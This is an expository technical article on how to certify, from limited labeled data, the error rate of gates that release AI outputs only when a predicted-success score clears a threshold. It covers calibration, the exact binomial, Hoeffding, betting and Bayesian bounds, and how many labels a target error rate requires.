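# Finite-sample guarantees on error rates when gating AI outputs by predicted success

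## What a gate does and what a guarantee about it says

A gate is a rule that accepts an AI output when a score predicts that the output is correct, and otherwise withholds it or passes it on, usually to a person. Companies use gates because AI systems make mistakes and produce more than people can check. The idea dates back to machines that recognized written characters in the 1950s. Later work showed how to prove, from a limited number of cases with known outcomes, that the accepted outputs are wrong no more often than a stated rate. Statisticians call such a proof a finite-sample guarantee because it holds for the number of cases in hand, not only as that number grows without limit.

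Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about their bills. The assistant drafts an answer to every question, and each draft gets a *success score*, a number meant to be higher when the draft is more likely to be correct. The score may come from the assistant's own model or from a separate predictor. The company picks a threshold, say 0.9. Drafts that score 0.9 or more go straight to the customer, and staff handle the rest.

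Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, built a gate of this kind around a small open model. After the model finishes an answer, a linear classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The model answered 81% of their test questions correctly, and nearly all of those questions tested reading comprehension. With the threshold at 0.53, the gate accepted 62% of the answers, and 95% of the accepted answers were correct.

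Two quantities describe any gate. The *acceptance rate* is the share of all outputs that the gate accepts, and the *error rate among accepted outputs* is the share of those that are wrong. (The research literature calls them coverage and selective risk.) To write the second one down, let "accepted" equal 1 for an output that the gate accepts and 0 otherwise, let "error" equal 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, and let E[ ] stand for the average over all the queries the assistant will face. Then

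error rate among accepted outputs = E[error × accepted] / E[accepted].

The product in the numerator equals 1 only when an answer is both wrong and released, so the numerator is the share of all queries that end in a released wrong answer. The denominator is the acceptance rate. Raising the threshold can only lower the acceptance rate or leave it unchanged. It usually lowers the error rate, but not always, because a bad score can rank wrong answers highest.

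A gate can be set to accept as many outputs as possible at a fixed error rate, or to make as few errors as possible at a fixed acceptance rate. A guarantee on the error rate belongs to the first approach, but much of the machine-learning work takes the second. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods for the second approach on 44 datasets and found no clear winner.

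Measuring an error rate also requires a rule for which answers count as wrong. Alves and Vermeersch counted a reading-comprehension answer as correct if it contained a reference answer or overlapped closely enough with one, and any error rate for their gate depends on that rule.

### The two denominators

Suppose the billing assistant receives 1,000 queries. The gate accepts 600 answers, of which 6 are wrong. The error rate among accepted outputs is 6/600, or 1%. The number of *accepted errors per query* is 6/1,000, or 0.6%. It always equals the acceptance rate times the error rate among accepted outputs (here 0.6 × 1%).

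The gap can matter much more than it does at these numbers. A much worse gate might accept only 12 of the 1,000 answers, 6 of them wrong. Its rate of accepted errors per query is also 0.6%, but half of the answers it releases are wrong. A company could truthfully advertise "an error rate of 0.6%" for either gate. A gate that accepts nothing has an error rate of zero per query, but its error rate among accepted outputs is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

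Counting errors per query is useful when models are chained. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies chains in which each model either answers a question or passes it to the next. At most one model's answer can be accepted for each question, so the stages' per-query error rates add up to the total. Error rates among accepted answers do not. In the paper's example, a stage accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets 2 wrong, which is an error rate of 2% per query but 20% among accepted answers. The 20% is still the relevant figure for someone who has just received an unchecked answer.

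Published figures for language models vary in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The newer model therefore made about two thirds fewer errors across all questions. The improvement is much smaller if we count only the questions each model answered, because gpt-5-thinking-mini got 54% of those wrong (26 of every 48) and o4-mini got 76% wrong.

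*AA-Omniscience*, another test of factual knowledge, from Artificial Analysis, uses a third denominator. It defines "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. Its main index, as Artificial Analysis (2025) described it, adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has 67% accuracy and an index of 43, so it gets about 24% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 73%, because 24 of the 33 percentage points that were not correct were wrong answers. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees "73%" without the denominator will probably conclude that the model is wrong three times out of four.

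### Why a score of 0.97 is not a guarantee

Suppose the assistant's answer to one customer has a score of 0.97. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) examine what can be concluded from such a score. They audited typed decision models, which choose among options that the caller describes in words and return a probability for each, such as 0.97 for "billing". They conclude that the probability supports a claim about groups of decisions, but not about the individual decision.

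At best, a score is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that 97% of all answers scoring 0.97 are correct. Suppose 1,000 answers score 0.97. Of these, 900 concern invoices, and 895 of those are right. The other 100 concern refunds, and 75 of those are right. In total, 970 are right, so the score is calibrated at that value, but a customer who receives one of the refund answers has a one-in-four chance of a wrong answer.

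A well-calibrated score can still be useless for gating. If 81% of a model's answers are right, a program that gives every answer a score of 0.81 is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch found something close to this in practice. They asked the model to state its confidence in its own answer and, in a separate call, to judge the answer. Both scores were fairly well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.07 between score and accuracy, compared with 0.22 for their trained classifier. Yet at a target of 95% accuracy, the classifier let through 62.1% of the answers, the separate judgment 0.5%, and the stated confidence none. Across 10,705 answers, the stated confidence took only 8 distinct values and the judgment only 13, so there were very few thresholds to choose from.

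A simple rescaling cut the classifier's calibration gap from 0.22 to 0.006. It kept the answers in the same order, so a gate with its threshold rescaled the same way would accept exactly the same answers. A gate uses only the order of the scores, so a threshold of 0.53 could correspond to 95% accuracy, and a threshold of 0.97 on some other score could correspond to 80%.

A score is well calibrated only for some set of cases, and someone has to measure its calibration on them. Brom and Weigang found that one typing error in the input overturned a decision that had a probability of 0.9999.

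### What the guarantee is about

A guarantee applies to a procedure for setting or checking a gate on a given population of queries. The procedure needs a *calibration set*, meaning labeled cases separate from those used to train the model or the score. Despite its name, it can be used to set or certify the gate whether or not the score is calibrated. The separation matters because a gate tends to look better on cases that helped to shape it. In one check by Alves and Vermeersch, a threshold they had chosen for 97% accuracy gave 94.2% on answers not used to choose it, which is nearly twice the intended error rate.

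The error rate on a calibration set can differ from the gate's true error rate. If the billing gate were wrong on 1.5% of the answers it accepts, a sample of 600 accepted answers would show six errors or fewer about one time in five, so six errors in 600 do not prove an error rate of 1%. Alves and Vermeersch acknowledge this. They report the accuracy of their accepted answers but offer no finite-sample bound on the gate's future error rate.

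To get a bound, the user must first choose two numbers. The *target error rate*, written α, is the highest error rate the user will tolerate. The *confidence level*, written 1−δ, is the minimum probability that the procedure avoids certifying a gate whose error rate exceeds α. This probability is taken over the random draw of labeled cases. If α is 1% and δ is 5%, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of certifying a gate whose error rate is above 1%.

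The 95% confidence level limits how often the test certifies a bad gate. It is not the probability that a certified gate is good. Suppose a hundred companies each test a gate, and all hundred gates have true error rates above 1%. On average, the procedure would certify at most five of them, and every certified gate would be bad.

The calibration set also has to resemble future queries in a sense that the proofs make exact. Under *independent draws*, every case comes from the same population, and the outcome of one case gives no information about the others. Twenty follow-up questions from one customer about one invoice are not independent. *Exchangeability* is a weaker condition, requiring only that the joint distribution of the cases not depend on their order, so that a new case is statistically like the calibration cases. Cards drawn from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent,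 since an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely.

Papers do not always distinguish between these two assumptions. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) states exchangeability as its assumption, but its proof uses independent draws to derive a binomial distribution. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states which of its theorems need only exchangeability and which need independent draws. Live traffic can violate both assumptions, for instance when customers start asking about a new tariff.

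Guarantees come in two strengths. Under a *high-probability guarantee*, the gate's error rate is at most α with probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets. Under an *average guarantee*, the error rate averaged over calibration sets is at most α, so a particular gate's error rate may exceed α.

The difference is large for anyone who uses only one gate. Suppose the target error rate is 1%, half of all calibration sets lead to gates with an error rate of 0.5%, the other half lead to gates with 1.5%, and all the gates accept equally often. The average error rate is then 1%, so the average guarantee holds, but a company has an even chance of running a gate whose error rate is 50% above the target. Wang and colleagues state explicitly that they average the error rate over calibration sets as well as future queries, and that they make no claim about each threshold that calibration might produce.

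Neither guarantee ensures that any single answer is correct. The gate was working as specified when it let through the wrong answers that the six customers received.

"At most 1% errors, guaranteed" can mean four different things, because the error rate can be measured over accepted answers or over all queries, and the guarantee can hold on average or with high probability. Wang and colleagues aim to control the average error rate among accepted answers. Sun and colleagues control the average number of accepted errors per query, and they compare methods at a budget of 0.45, which allows up to 45% of all queries to end in an accepted wrong answer. A guarantee at that level would be useless for the billing assistant. Dong and Shinnou give a high-probability guarantee on the error rate among accepted answers, which is what most people would assume the phrase means.

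### From Chow's reject option to language models

Engineers first knew the gate as the *reject option*. C. K. Chow published early papers on it in 1957 and 1970. The second, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the optimal rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. The rule is to withhold the most probable answer when its probability is below a threshold, which depends on costs. In Brom and Weigang's version, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a wrong action. If one wrong bill costs as much as 100 reviews, the assistant should release only answers whose probability of being correct is above 0.99.

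This is optimal if the probabilities are correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that Chow's papers dealt with the case where the underlying distributions are fully known. Nobody knows those distributions for customers' questions. Low confidence is also only one reason to withhold an answer. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguous inputs, where the model cannot recover the right answer, from novel inputs, which differ too much from its training data. A model can be confidently wrong about novel inputs.

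El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name *selective classification* and gave the definitions of coverage and risk that later papers use. They did not assume that the data distribution was known, and their results hold with probability at least 1−δ over the training sample. They assumed an idealized setting in which some available classifier makes no mistakes, and asked how much a system could answer if it were never allowed to be wrong. The best strategy is to answer only where every classifier that fits the training data gives the same answer. With a finite list of candidate classifiers, this strategy answers a guaranteed share of cases, which grows with the sample size. With linear classifiers, there are distributions for which any rule that makes no errors must reject every case.

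Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allowed some errors and used an already trained network. They ranked images by the network's largest output value, tried a series of thresholds on labeled images, and used the binomial distribution to compute an upper limit on the error rate at each threshold. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they set a target error rate of 2% at a confidence level of 99.9%, and counted an error only when the true label was missing from the network's five best guesses. Using about 25,000 labeled images, they obtained a gate that accepted 59% of new images and was wrong on 1.9% of those. When only the best guess counted, the gate for the same target accepted 26%.

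Their proof assumes nothing about the quality of the score. If the score ranks answers badly, the gate accepts fewer answers or fails to qualify, but the guarantee stays valid. The method can therefore be applied to language models, whose confidence scores have no theory behind them. Dong and Shinnou apply the same reasoning to question answering, with any uncertainty score. They note that a threshold on the raw score does not by itself guarantee an error rate, so they compute an upper limit on the error rate at each candidate threshold, adjusted for the number of candidates, and keep the most permissive threshold whose limit stays within the target. If no candidate meets the target, the procedure returns no threshold.

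## Bounding the error rate of one fixed gate

The simplest gate to certify is one that nobody adjusts after seeing the labels. Suppose the billing company sets its threshold at 0.9 and only then collects a calibration set. It wants to know whether the error rate among accepted outputs is at most 1%, at a confidence level of 95%. (If it also used the labels to choose the threshold, it would need a stricter test.)

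The company draws past queries at random, and the gate accepts n of the drafted answers. Experts mark each accepted answer right or wrong. They can skip the withheld answers, because the error rate in question concerns accepted answers only. Write p for the gate's true error rate. If the cases are independent draws, each label is like the toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability p, and the number of errors K has a binomial distribution:

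P(K = j) = C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick which j of the n answers are wrong.

### The exact bound

In 1934 the statisticians C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson turned this formula into a limit on p. Suppose the experts find k errors. A high error rate makes so few errors unlikely, and the higher the rate, the less likely they are. So there is one rate b at which k or fewer errors would turn up with probability exactly δ:

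The upper bound b is the error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors in n independent trials equals δ: Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ.

This b is the *Clopper–Pearson upper bound*. The company certifies the gate if b is at most the target α.

With no errors, only the first term remains, so the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ, which gives b = 1 − δ^(1/n). For 600 accepted answers and δ = 5%, b is 0.498%, and the gate passes easily.

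With three errors in 600, the equation has four terms:

(1 − b)^600 + 600 b (1 − b)^599 + 179,700 b² (1 − b)^598 + 35,820,200 b³ (1 − b)^597 = 0.05.

Solving numerically gives b = 1.287%. The company observed an error rate of 0.5%, half its target, but cannot certify the gate because a gate with a true error rate of 1% would produce three errors or fewer in about 15% of such samples. That 15% is a *p-value*. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats certification as a test of the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds α, which the company rejects if the p-value is at most δ. Checking whether b is at most α gives the same result.

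To see that the bound is valid, let p be the true error rate. The bound falls below p only if the experts find so few errors that a gate with rate p would produce that many or fewer with probability below δ. Take the largest count for which this is true. The bound fails only when K is at or below that count, which by definition happens with probability below δ. This holds for every p, so the company doesn't need to assume anything about its gate's error rate in advance.

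"Exact" refers to the binomial formula. The actual risk of a false certificate is usually below δ, because errors come in whole numbers. With 600 accepted answers, one error gives a bound of 0.79% and two give 1.05%, so the gate meets a 1% limit only with at most one error. A gate with a true error rate just above 1% has that few errors about 1.7% of the time, well under the permitted 5%.

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) notes in its proofs that b equals the (1 − δ) quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Beta distributions are a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Most spreadsheets have a function for this quantile, so nobody needs to solve the equation by hand.

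### When the number of accepted cases is random

The derivation treats n as a fixed number, but the company does not control n. If it draws 1,000 queries, the gate might accept 580 or 630 of the answers.

This does no harm. Consider only the calibration sets in which the gate accepts exactly 580 answers. Within that group, the accepted answers are 580 independent draws from the population of accepted answers, so the bound fails in at most 5% of the group. The same is true for 581, 582 and every other value of n. Geifman and El-Yaniv complete the proof by averaging over the groups:

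P(bound fails) = Σ P(bound fails, given n accepted) × P(n accepted) ≤ δ.

If the gate accepts nothing, the bound is 100% and the company certifies nothing.

*Certified by Abstention* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a threshold that depends on the calibration scores but not on the labels. For example, a company might accept every answer that scores at least as high as the 600th-highest score in its calibration set. Given the value of that score, the number of errors among the 599 answers above it is binomial, so the Clopper–Pearson bound holds for each possible value and therefore overall.

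The averaging is not valid if the sample size n depends on the labels, as it does when a company keeps labeling until the results look good.

### Two looser bounds

Many papers on risk control use bounds that apply to any loss between 0 and 1. The best known is Hoeffding's, from 1963. With confidence 1 − δ, the true average is at most

k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved an alternative that uses the sample variance V, a measure of how much the losses differ from one another:

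k/n + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The table below gives all three bounds at 95% confidence. The last row uses real data from Brom and Weigang. Jev, a commercial decision model, made 6 errors among the 819 Portuguese-language answers that it rated at a confidence of 0.97 or more.

| Errors among accepted answers | Observed rate | Clopper–Pearson | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
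|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 600 | 0% | 0.50% | 1.44% | 5.00% |
| 3 of 600 | 0.50% | 1.29% | 2.72% | 5.50% |
| 6 of 819 | 0.73% | 1.44% | 2.59% | 5.01% |

Hoeffding's bound adds the same five percentage points to the first sample as to the second. Its margin depends only on n and δ, so it has to be wide enough for the worst case, an error rate near 50%. A right-or-wrong outcome with error rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.005 at 0.5%. At low error rates, the observed rate therefore varies far less between samples, and Hoeffding's margin is much wider than necessary. Even with no errors, a company using this bound would need 14,979 accepted cases to certify 1%, compared with 299 using the exact bound.

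The empirical Bernstein bound accounts for the low variance, and its middle term is under 0.8 points for three errors in 600. The last term is needed because the variance is estimated from the sample. It shrinks quickly as n grows, but at 600 cases it is still 1.44 points, which alone exceeds the target.

For right-or-wrong outcomes, then, there is little reason to use either. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the fact that the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is never above Hoeffding's. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) write that the exact bound "should always be used" when the loss is 0 or 1.

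### Graded losses

Some outputs are partly right. Suppose the assistant copies 20 fields from each invoice, and the company counts the share of wrong fields as the loss. In a sample of 600 accepted invoices, 60 have one wrong field each and the rest are perfect. The average loss is 60 × 0.05 / 600, or 0.5%, the same as for three wholly wrong answers in 600. But the total loss no longer has a binomial distribution, so the exact bound does not apply to it. (The company could count any invoice with a wrong field as an error and use the exact bound. The observed error rate would then be 10%, and the question would be a different one.)

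Hoeffding's bound for the invoices is 5.50%, as before, and the empirical Bernstein bound falls to 2.10% because the losses vary less. Bates and colleagues offer a better bound, which combines a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality with one by Bentkus. Bentkus's inequality covers any loss between 0 and 1 by taking the binomial probability for a right-or-wrong loss with the same average and multiplying it by e, about 2.72. The combined bound for the invoices is 1.53%. It ignores the variance, so it would also be 1.53% for three wholly wrong answers.

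A bound with a variance term is tighter than Hoeffding's only under certain conditions, which Kotte (2026) worked out in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* At δ = 10%, the empirical Bernstein bound cannot be tighter with fewer than 35 accepted cases, and with 35 or more, it is tighter only if the sample variance is below a limit that depends on n. Kotte tested gates on extracted names, structured records, answers to questions and classifications, some with graded losses. The condition held for only 40.7% of the candidate sets of accepted outputs, but for nearly all the sets that Hoeffding's bound could certify.

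### Testing by betting

All the bounds so far assume that the company looks at its results once, at a sample size chosen without looking at the labels. That is awkward when each label takes an expert's time. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out that anyone who fixes a labeling budget in advance does not yet know how many labels the question needs. They may waste labels or run out.

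If the company recomputes the exact bound as labels arrive and stops when the bound drops below 1%, it is more likely to certify a bad gate than if it checked only once, even though each check is valid by itself. Suppose it checks after 300, 500 and 700 accepted answers. It would certify with no errors at the first check, at most one at the second or at most two at the third. A gate with a true error rate of 1% passes the first check with probability 4.9%. The second check raises its total chance of being certified to 6.9%, and the third raises it to 7.8%.

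More frequent checks raise the error rate further. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured this for leaderboards of language models. With six equally good models, 2,000 simulated test items and 200 checks at a nominal error level of 5%, the standard methods wrongly ranked some model above another in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with under 4% at a single planned check. A test designed for continuous checking erred in 1.6% of runs across all 200 checks.

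Such tests are called *anytime-valid*. The probability of a false certificate stays at or below δ however often the user checks the data and whenever they stop. One way to build these tests is to treat testing as a gambling game. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops this approach into a general method for bounded losses.

To certify the billing gate, the company bets against the hypothesis that the error rate is 1% or more. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each label it chooses a stake κ, using only the labels it has already seen. When the label arrives, with r = 1 for a wrong answer and r = 0 for a right one, it updates its wealth:

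new wealth = old wealth × (1 + κ(α − r)).

With α = 1% and κ = 0.5, each right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.005, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.505. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the company loses on average. The company can't change this by choosing different stakes, because it sets each stake before it sees the label.

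The company certifies the gate when its wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20. This is safe because of a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a gambler's wealth starts at 1, never goes negative and does not grow on average, the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the average final wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair or losing game. The bound covers every moment at which the company might stop, so the company can check after every label without weakening the guarantee.

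With the half stake, the wealth passes 20 after 601 right answers in a row. One wrong answer along the way delays that to 739 labels. A stake of 1 needs only 302 right answers in a row, but a single error removes 99% of the wealth. The best constant stake depends on the true error rate, which the company does not know. If the rate is 0.2%, the best stake is about 0.81, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 620 labels on average. That is close to the lower bound in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which is about 550 labels on average for a sequential test with a 5% risk of false certification and a 95% chance of certifying this gate.

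Practical methods adjust the stake as they go, so the result can depend on the order of the labels. Kotte guards against a lucky order by running the game on 22 orderings chosen in advance and using the lowest final wealth.

To get an upper bound instead of a yes or no, the company can play a separate game for each possible error rate. It rejects the rates whose games have won it enough money, and the highest remaining rate is the bound. This also works for graded losses, where betting gives the tightest bound. With a constant stake of 1, the bound for the 600 invoices is 1.01%, compared with 1.53% for the combined bound above. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) gives an explicit formula for the stakes, with a maximum of 1. On the invoices, the stake would settle at that maximum after a few dozen cases.

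For rare right-or-wrong errors, the same stake gives a loose bound: about 2.4% for three errors in 600, nearly twice the exact bound. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) reports this problem in a comparison of nine bounds, tested on requests to a personal assistant with 549 calibration cases, a 90% confidence level and a limit on accepted errors per query. At a 1% target, the gate accepted 48.5% of new requests with the exact bound, 6.0% with the betting bound, and none with the Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein bound.

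At the 1% target, betting accepted less than the exact bound, probably because Basu caps the stakes at 0.5. With 549 cases, betting with the stake held at that cap can certify a 1% error rate only if there are no accepted errors, while the exact bound can certify it with up to two. At a 2% target, betting accepted 62.7%, compared with 59.1% for the exact bound.

A company that can fix its sample size in advance and has right-or-wrong labels should use the exact bound. The drawbacks of betting are worth accepting when the company wants to be able to stop early or when losses vary in degree.

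### The Bayesian bound

A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses how plausible each error rate is before seeing any labels, and updates it with the data. The usual default, the uniform prior, treats all error rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, after k errors in n accepted answers, the updated distribution is a Beta with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Brom and Weigang studied a gate that uses this distribution's 95% quantile as an upper bound on the error rate (they write it as a lower bound on accuracy).

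The exact bound is the same quantile with n − k in place of n − k + 1. The Bayesian bound after 600 answers therefore equals the exact bound after 601 answers with the same number of errors. For three errors in 600 answers, the Bayesian bound is 1.285% and the exact bound is 1.287%.

Brom and Weigang also compared the two rules on real decisions, testing the thresholds in the same order for both. The Bayesian rule accepted at most 3.0 more items per 1,000 and fell below the promised accuracy at most 0.06 percentage points more often.

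The exact bound is equivalent to a Bayesian bound whose prior concentrates its weight on error rates near 100%. For the same number of errors, it requires exactly one more correct answer than the Bayesian rule with a uniform prior. Without that extra answer, the formal guarantee narrowly fails. At 95% confidence, the uniform-prior rule certifies an error rate of at most 1% after 298 answers without an error, while the exact rule requires 299. A gate with a true error rate of 1% has a 5.004% probability of producing 298 answers without an error, slightly above the 5% allowed.

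The two bounds are nearly equal, but they mean different things. The exact bound limits how often the procedure certifies bad gates, whatever their true error rates are. Under the Bayesian bound, given the prior and the labels, there is a 95% probability that this particular gate's error rate is below 1.285%. That is closer to what a manager wants to know, but it depends on the prior being accurate. In the earlier example of a hundred companies with bad gates, a Bayesian who gives each certified gate a 95% chance of being good is wrong about all of them.

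The uniform prior is also unlikely to match anyone's beliefs, since it gives an error rate between 98% and 99% the same probability as one below 1%. A company may prefer a prior based on its experience with similar gates, and the two bounds can then differ widely. If it counts that experience as 1,000 right answers and no wrong ones, its Bayesian bound is 0.30% before the experts label any cases.

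## How many labeled cases an error rate of 1% or less requires

The exact bound is used to calculate a limit on the error rate from a set of labels. A company planning its labeling needs to do the reverse and calculate how many labels a target error rate requires. The *zero-failure test* gives the smallest number that can be enough. It certifies a gate only if the experts find no errors among a fixed number of accepted answers.

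### When no errors appear

After n accepted answers without an error, the exact bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). The gate passes if this is at most α, which is the same as (1 − α)^n ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For a 1% target at 95% confidence, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, so the company needs 299 accepted answers without an error.

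When α is small, ln(1 − α) is very close to −α, and −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. The sample size at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/α. Read the other way, n accepted answers without an error show that the error rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The exact sample sizes are:

| Target error rate | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
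|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Cutting the risk of a false certificate from 5% to 1% takes about 54% more labels, while cutting the target error rate to a tenth takes ten times as many. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, labeling takes about 25 hours for the 1% target at 95% confidence, 250 hours for the 0.1% target, and 2,500 hours for the 0.01% target, which is more than a year of work for one person. Using a model as a judge can save some of this labor. Even the 0.01% target can matter in practice, since a system that takes a hundred steps per task may need roughly that rate at each step.

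An unbroken run of correct answers can support a claim that the error rate is at most 1%, but never that it is zero, as Chang (2026) argues in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, which derives the same sample-size rule. Some analysts avoid reporting a rate of zero by adding half an error and half a right answer to the counts. This gives a more sensible estimate, but not a bound. In one of Chang's examples, the adjusted estimate falls to 5% after only 9 clean cases, and by the same formula it falls to 1% after 49. Yet a gate that is wrong 2% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 49 answers in a row right.

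The count also has to start at a point fixed in advance. If the company restarts the count after every error and certifies the gate once it has seen 299 right answers in a row, a gate with a true error rate of 1% has about an 80% chance of passing within its first 3,000 labeled answers.

### The chance that a good gate passes

So far the calculation limits only the chance of certifying a bad gate. The company also wants its good gates to pass, and the chance that a good gate passes is the test's *power*.

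The zero-failure test often fails gates that meet the target. A gate with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, has a 22% chance (0.995^299) of getting 299 answers in a row right. To pass 80% of the time, a gate needs a true error rate of about 0.075%, roughly one-thirteenth of the target. That ratio is about the same for any small target at 95% confidence.

The company can fix this by labeling more answers and allowing a few errors. If the plan allows c errors, the company needs the smallest n for which the exact bound after c errors is at most α. Suppose the plan allows one error, with a 1% target and 95% confidence. A gate with an error rate of exactly 1% must then have at most a 5% chance of passing. Its chance is 5.02% with 472 answers and 4.98% with 473, so the plan needs 473. The next table lists other plans for the same target and confidence, and the chance that each of two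 good gates would pass them.

| Errors allowed | Accepted answers to label | Highest observed rate that passes | Passes if true rate is 0.2% | Passes if true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | 93% | 46% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% | 98% | 57% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 0.62% | over 99% | 82% |

The first error allowed costs 174 extra labels, the second 155 and the third 145. (The increments keep shrinking toward 100, because a gate at the target makes one error per hundred answers on average.)

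For a gate with a true error rate of 0.5%, the smallest plan with at least an 80% chance of passing allows 12 errors. The next smaller plan, which allows 11 errors in 1,818 labels, has a 79.5% chance. So a company whose gate has an error rate of half the target needs more than six times as many labels as the zero-failure test uses to have an 80% chance of passing.

The company has to choose the plan before it sees the labels, because moving to a larger plan after failing a smaller one raises the risk of a false certificate, as does checking the exact bound repeatedly. It can use a two-stage plan if it splits the allowed 5% risk between the stages. For example, it could certify after 368 answers if none are wrong, and otherwise continue to a total of 555 and certify if at most one is wrong. Each stage has at most a 2.5% risk of a false certificate, so the total risk is at most 5%.

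How many labels the company needs depends heavily on how far its gate is below the target. The following are the smallest plans that give at least an 80% chance of certifying 1% at 95% confidence:

| True error rate | Accepted answers to label | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 473 | 1 |
| 0.2% | 628 | 2 |
| 0.3% | 913 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 1,941 | 12 |
| 0.7% | about 5,900 | 46 |
| 0.8% | about 14,000 | 120 |
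| 0.9% | about 58,500 | about 545 |

When the true error rate p is close to the target α, the required sample size is roughly 6.2 × α(1 − α) / (α − p)². The 6.2 is the square of 1.645 + 0.842, the points on the normal curve that correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power. Because the gap α − p is squared, halving it requires about four times as many labels, as the last two rows show. A gate whose true error rate equals the target has at most a 5% chance of passing, however large the sample.

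When error rates are small, the number of errors a plan must allow depends mostly on the ratio of the true rate to the target. Certifying 0.1% for a gate whose true rate is 0.05% again takes a plan that allows up to 12 errors, but it requires about 19,400 labels.

A company has to choose a plan before it knows the true error rate. If it plans for 0.2% and labels 628 answers, but the true rate is 0.5%, it has only a 39% chance of passing the test. It can label a small pilot sample first to estimate the rate, as long as it leaves those answers out of the test. It can also use the betting tests described earlier, which don't require a guess but have other drawbacks. Or it can decide in advance on a stricter threshold. If that lowers the true error rate from 0.5% to 0.2%, it cuts the labeling by two thirds, but the gate will accept a smaller share of answers for as long as it is in use.

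### Which outputs need a label

For a fixed gate, all these figures count accepted answers. If the billing gate accepts 60% of drafts, the company needs to generate about 500 drafts to get 299 accepted ones. It can keep drawing queries until the gate has accepted 299 drafts, because that stopping point does not depend on the labels.

A strict gate requires generating more drafts but not labeling more of them. At an acceptance rate of 5%, the company still needs 299 labels but must generate about 6,000 drafts. This is usually worthwhile for short answers to customers, but it may not be for an agent that runs for hours on each task.

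A limit on accepted errors per query requires fewer labels. To certify 1% on that measure, the company needs 299 *queries* without an accepted error. The gate withholds about 120 of the drafts, which can't be accepted errors, so the experts label only about 180. But the guarantee is weaker, because with 60% acceptance, a limit of 1% per query allows an error rate of 1.67% among the answers customers receive.

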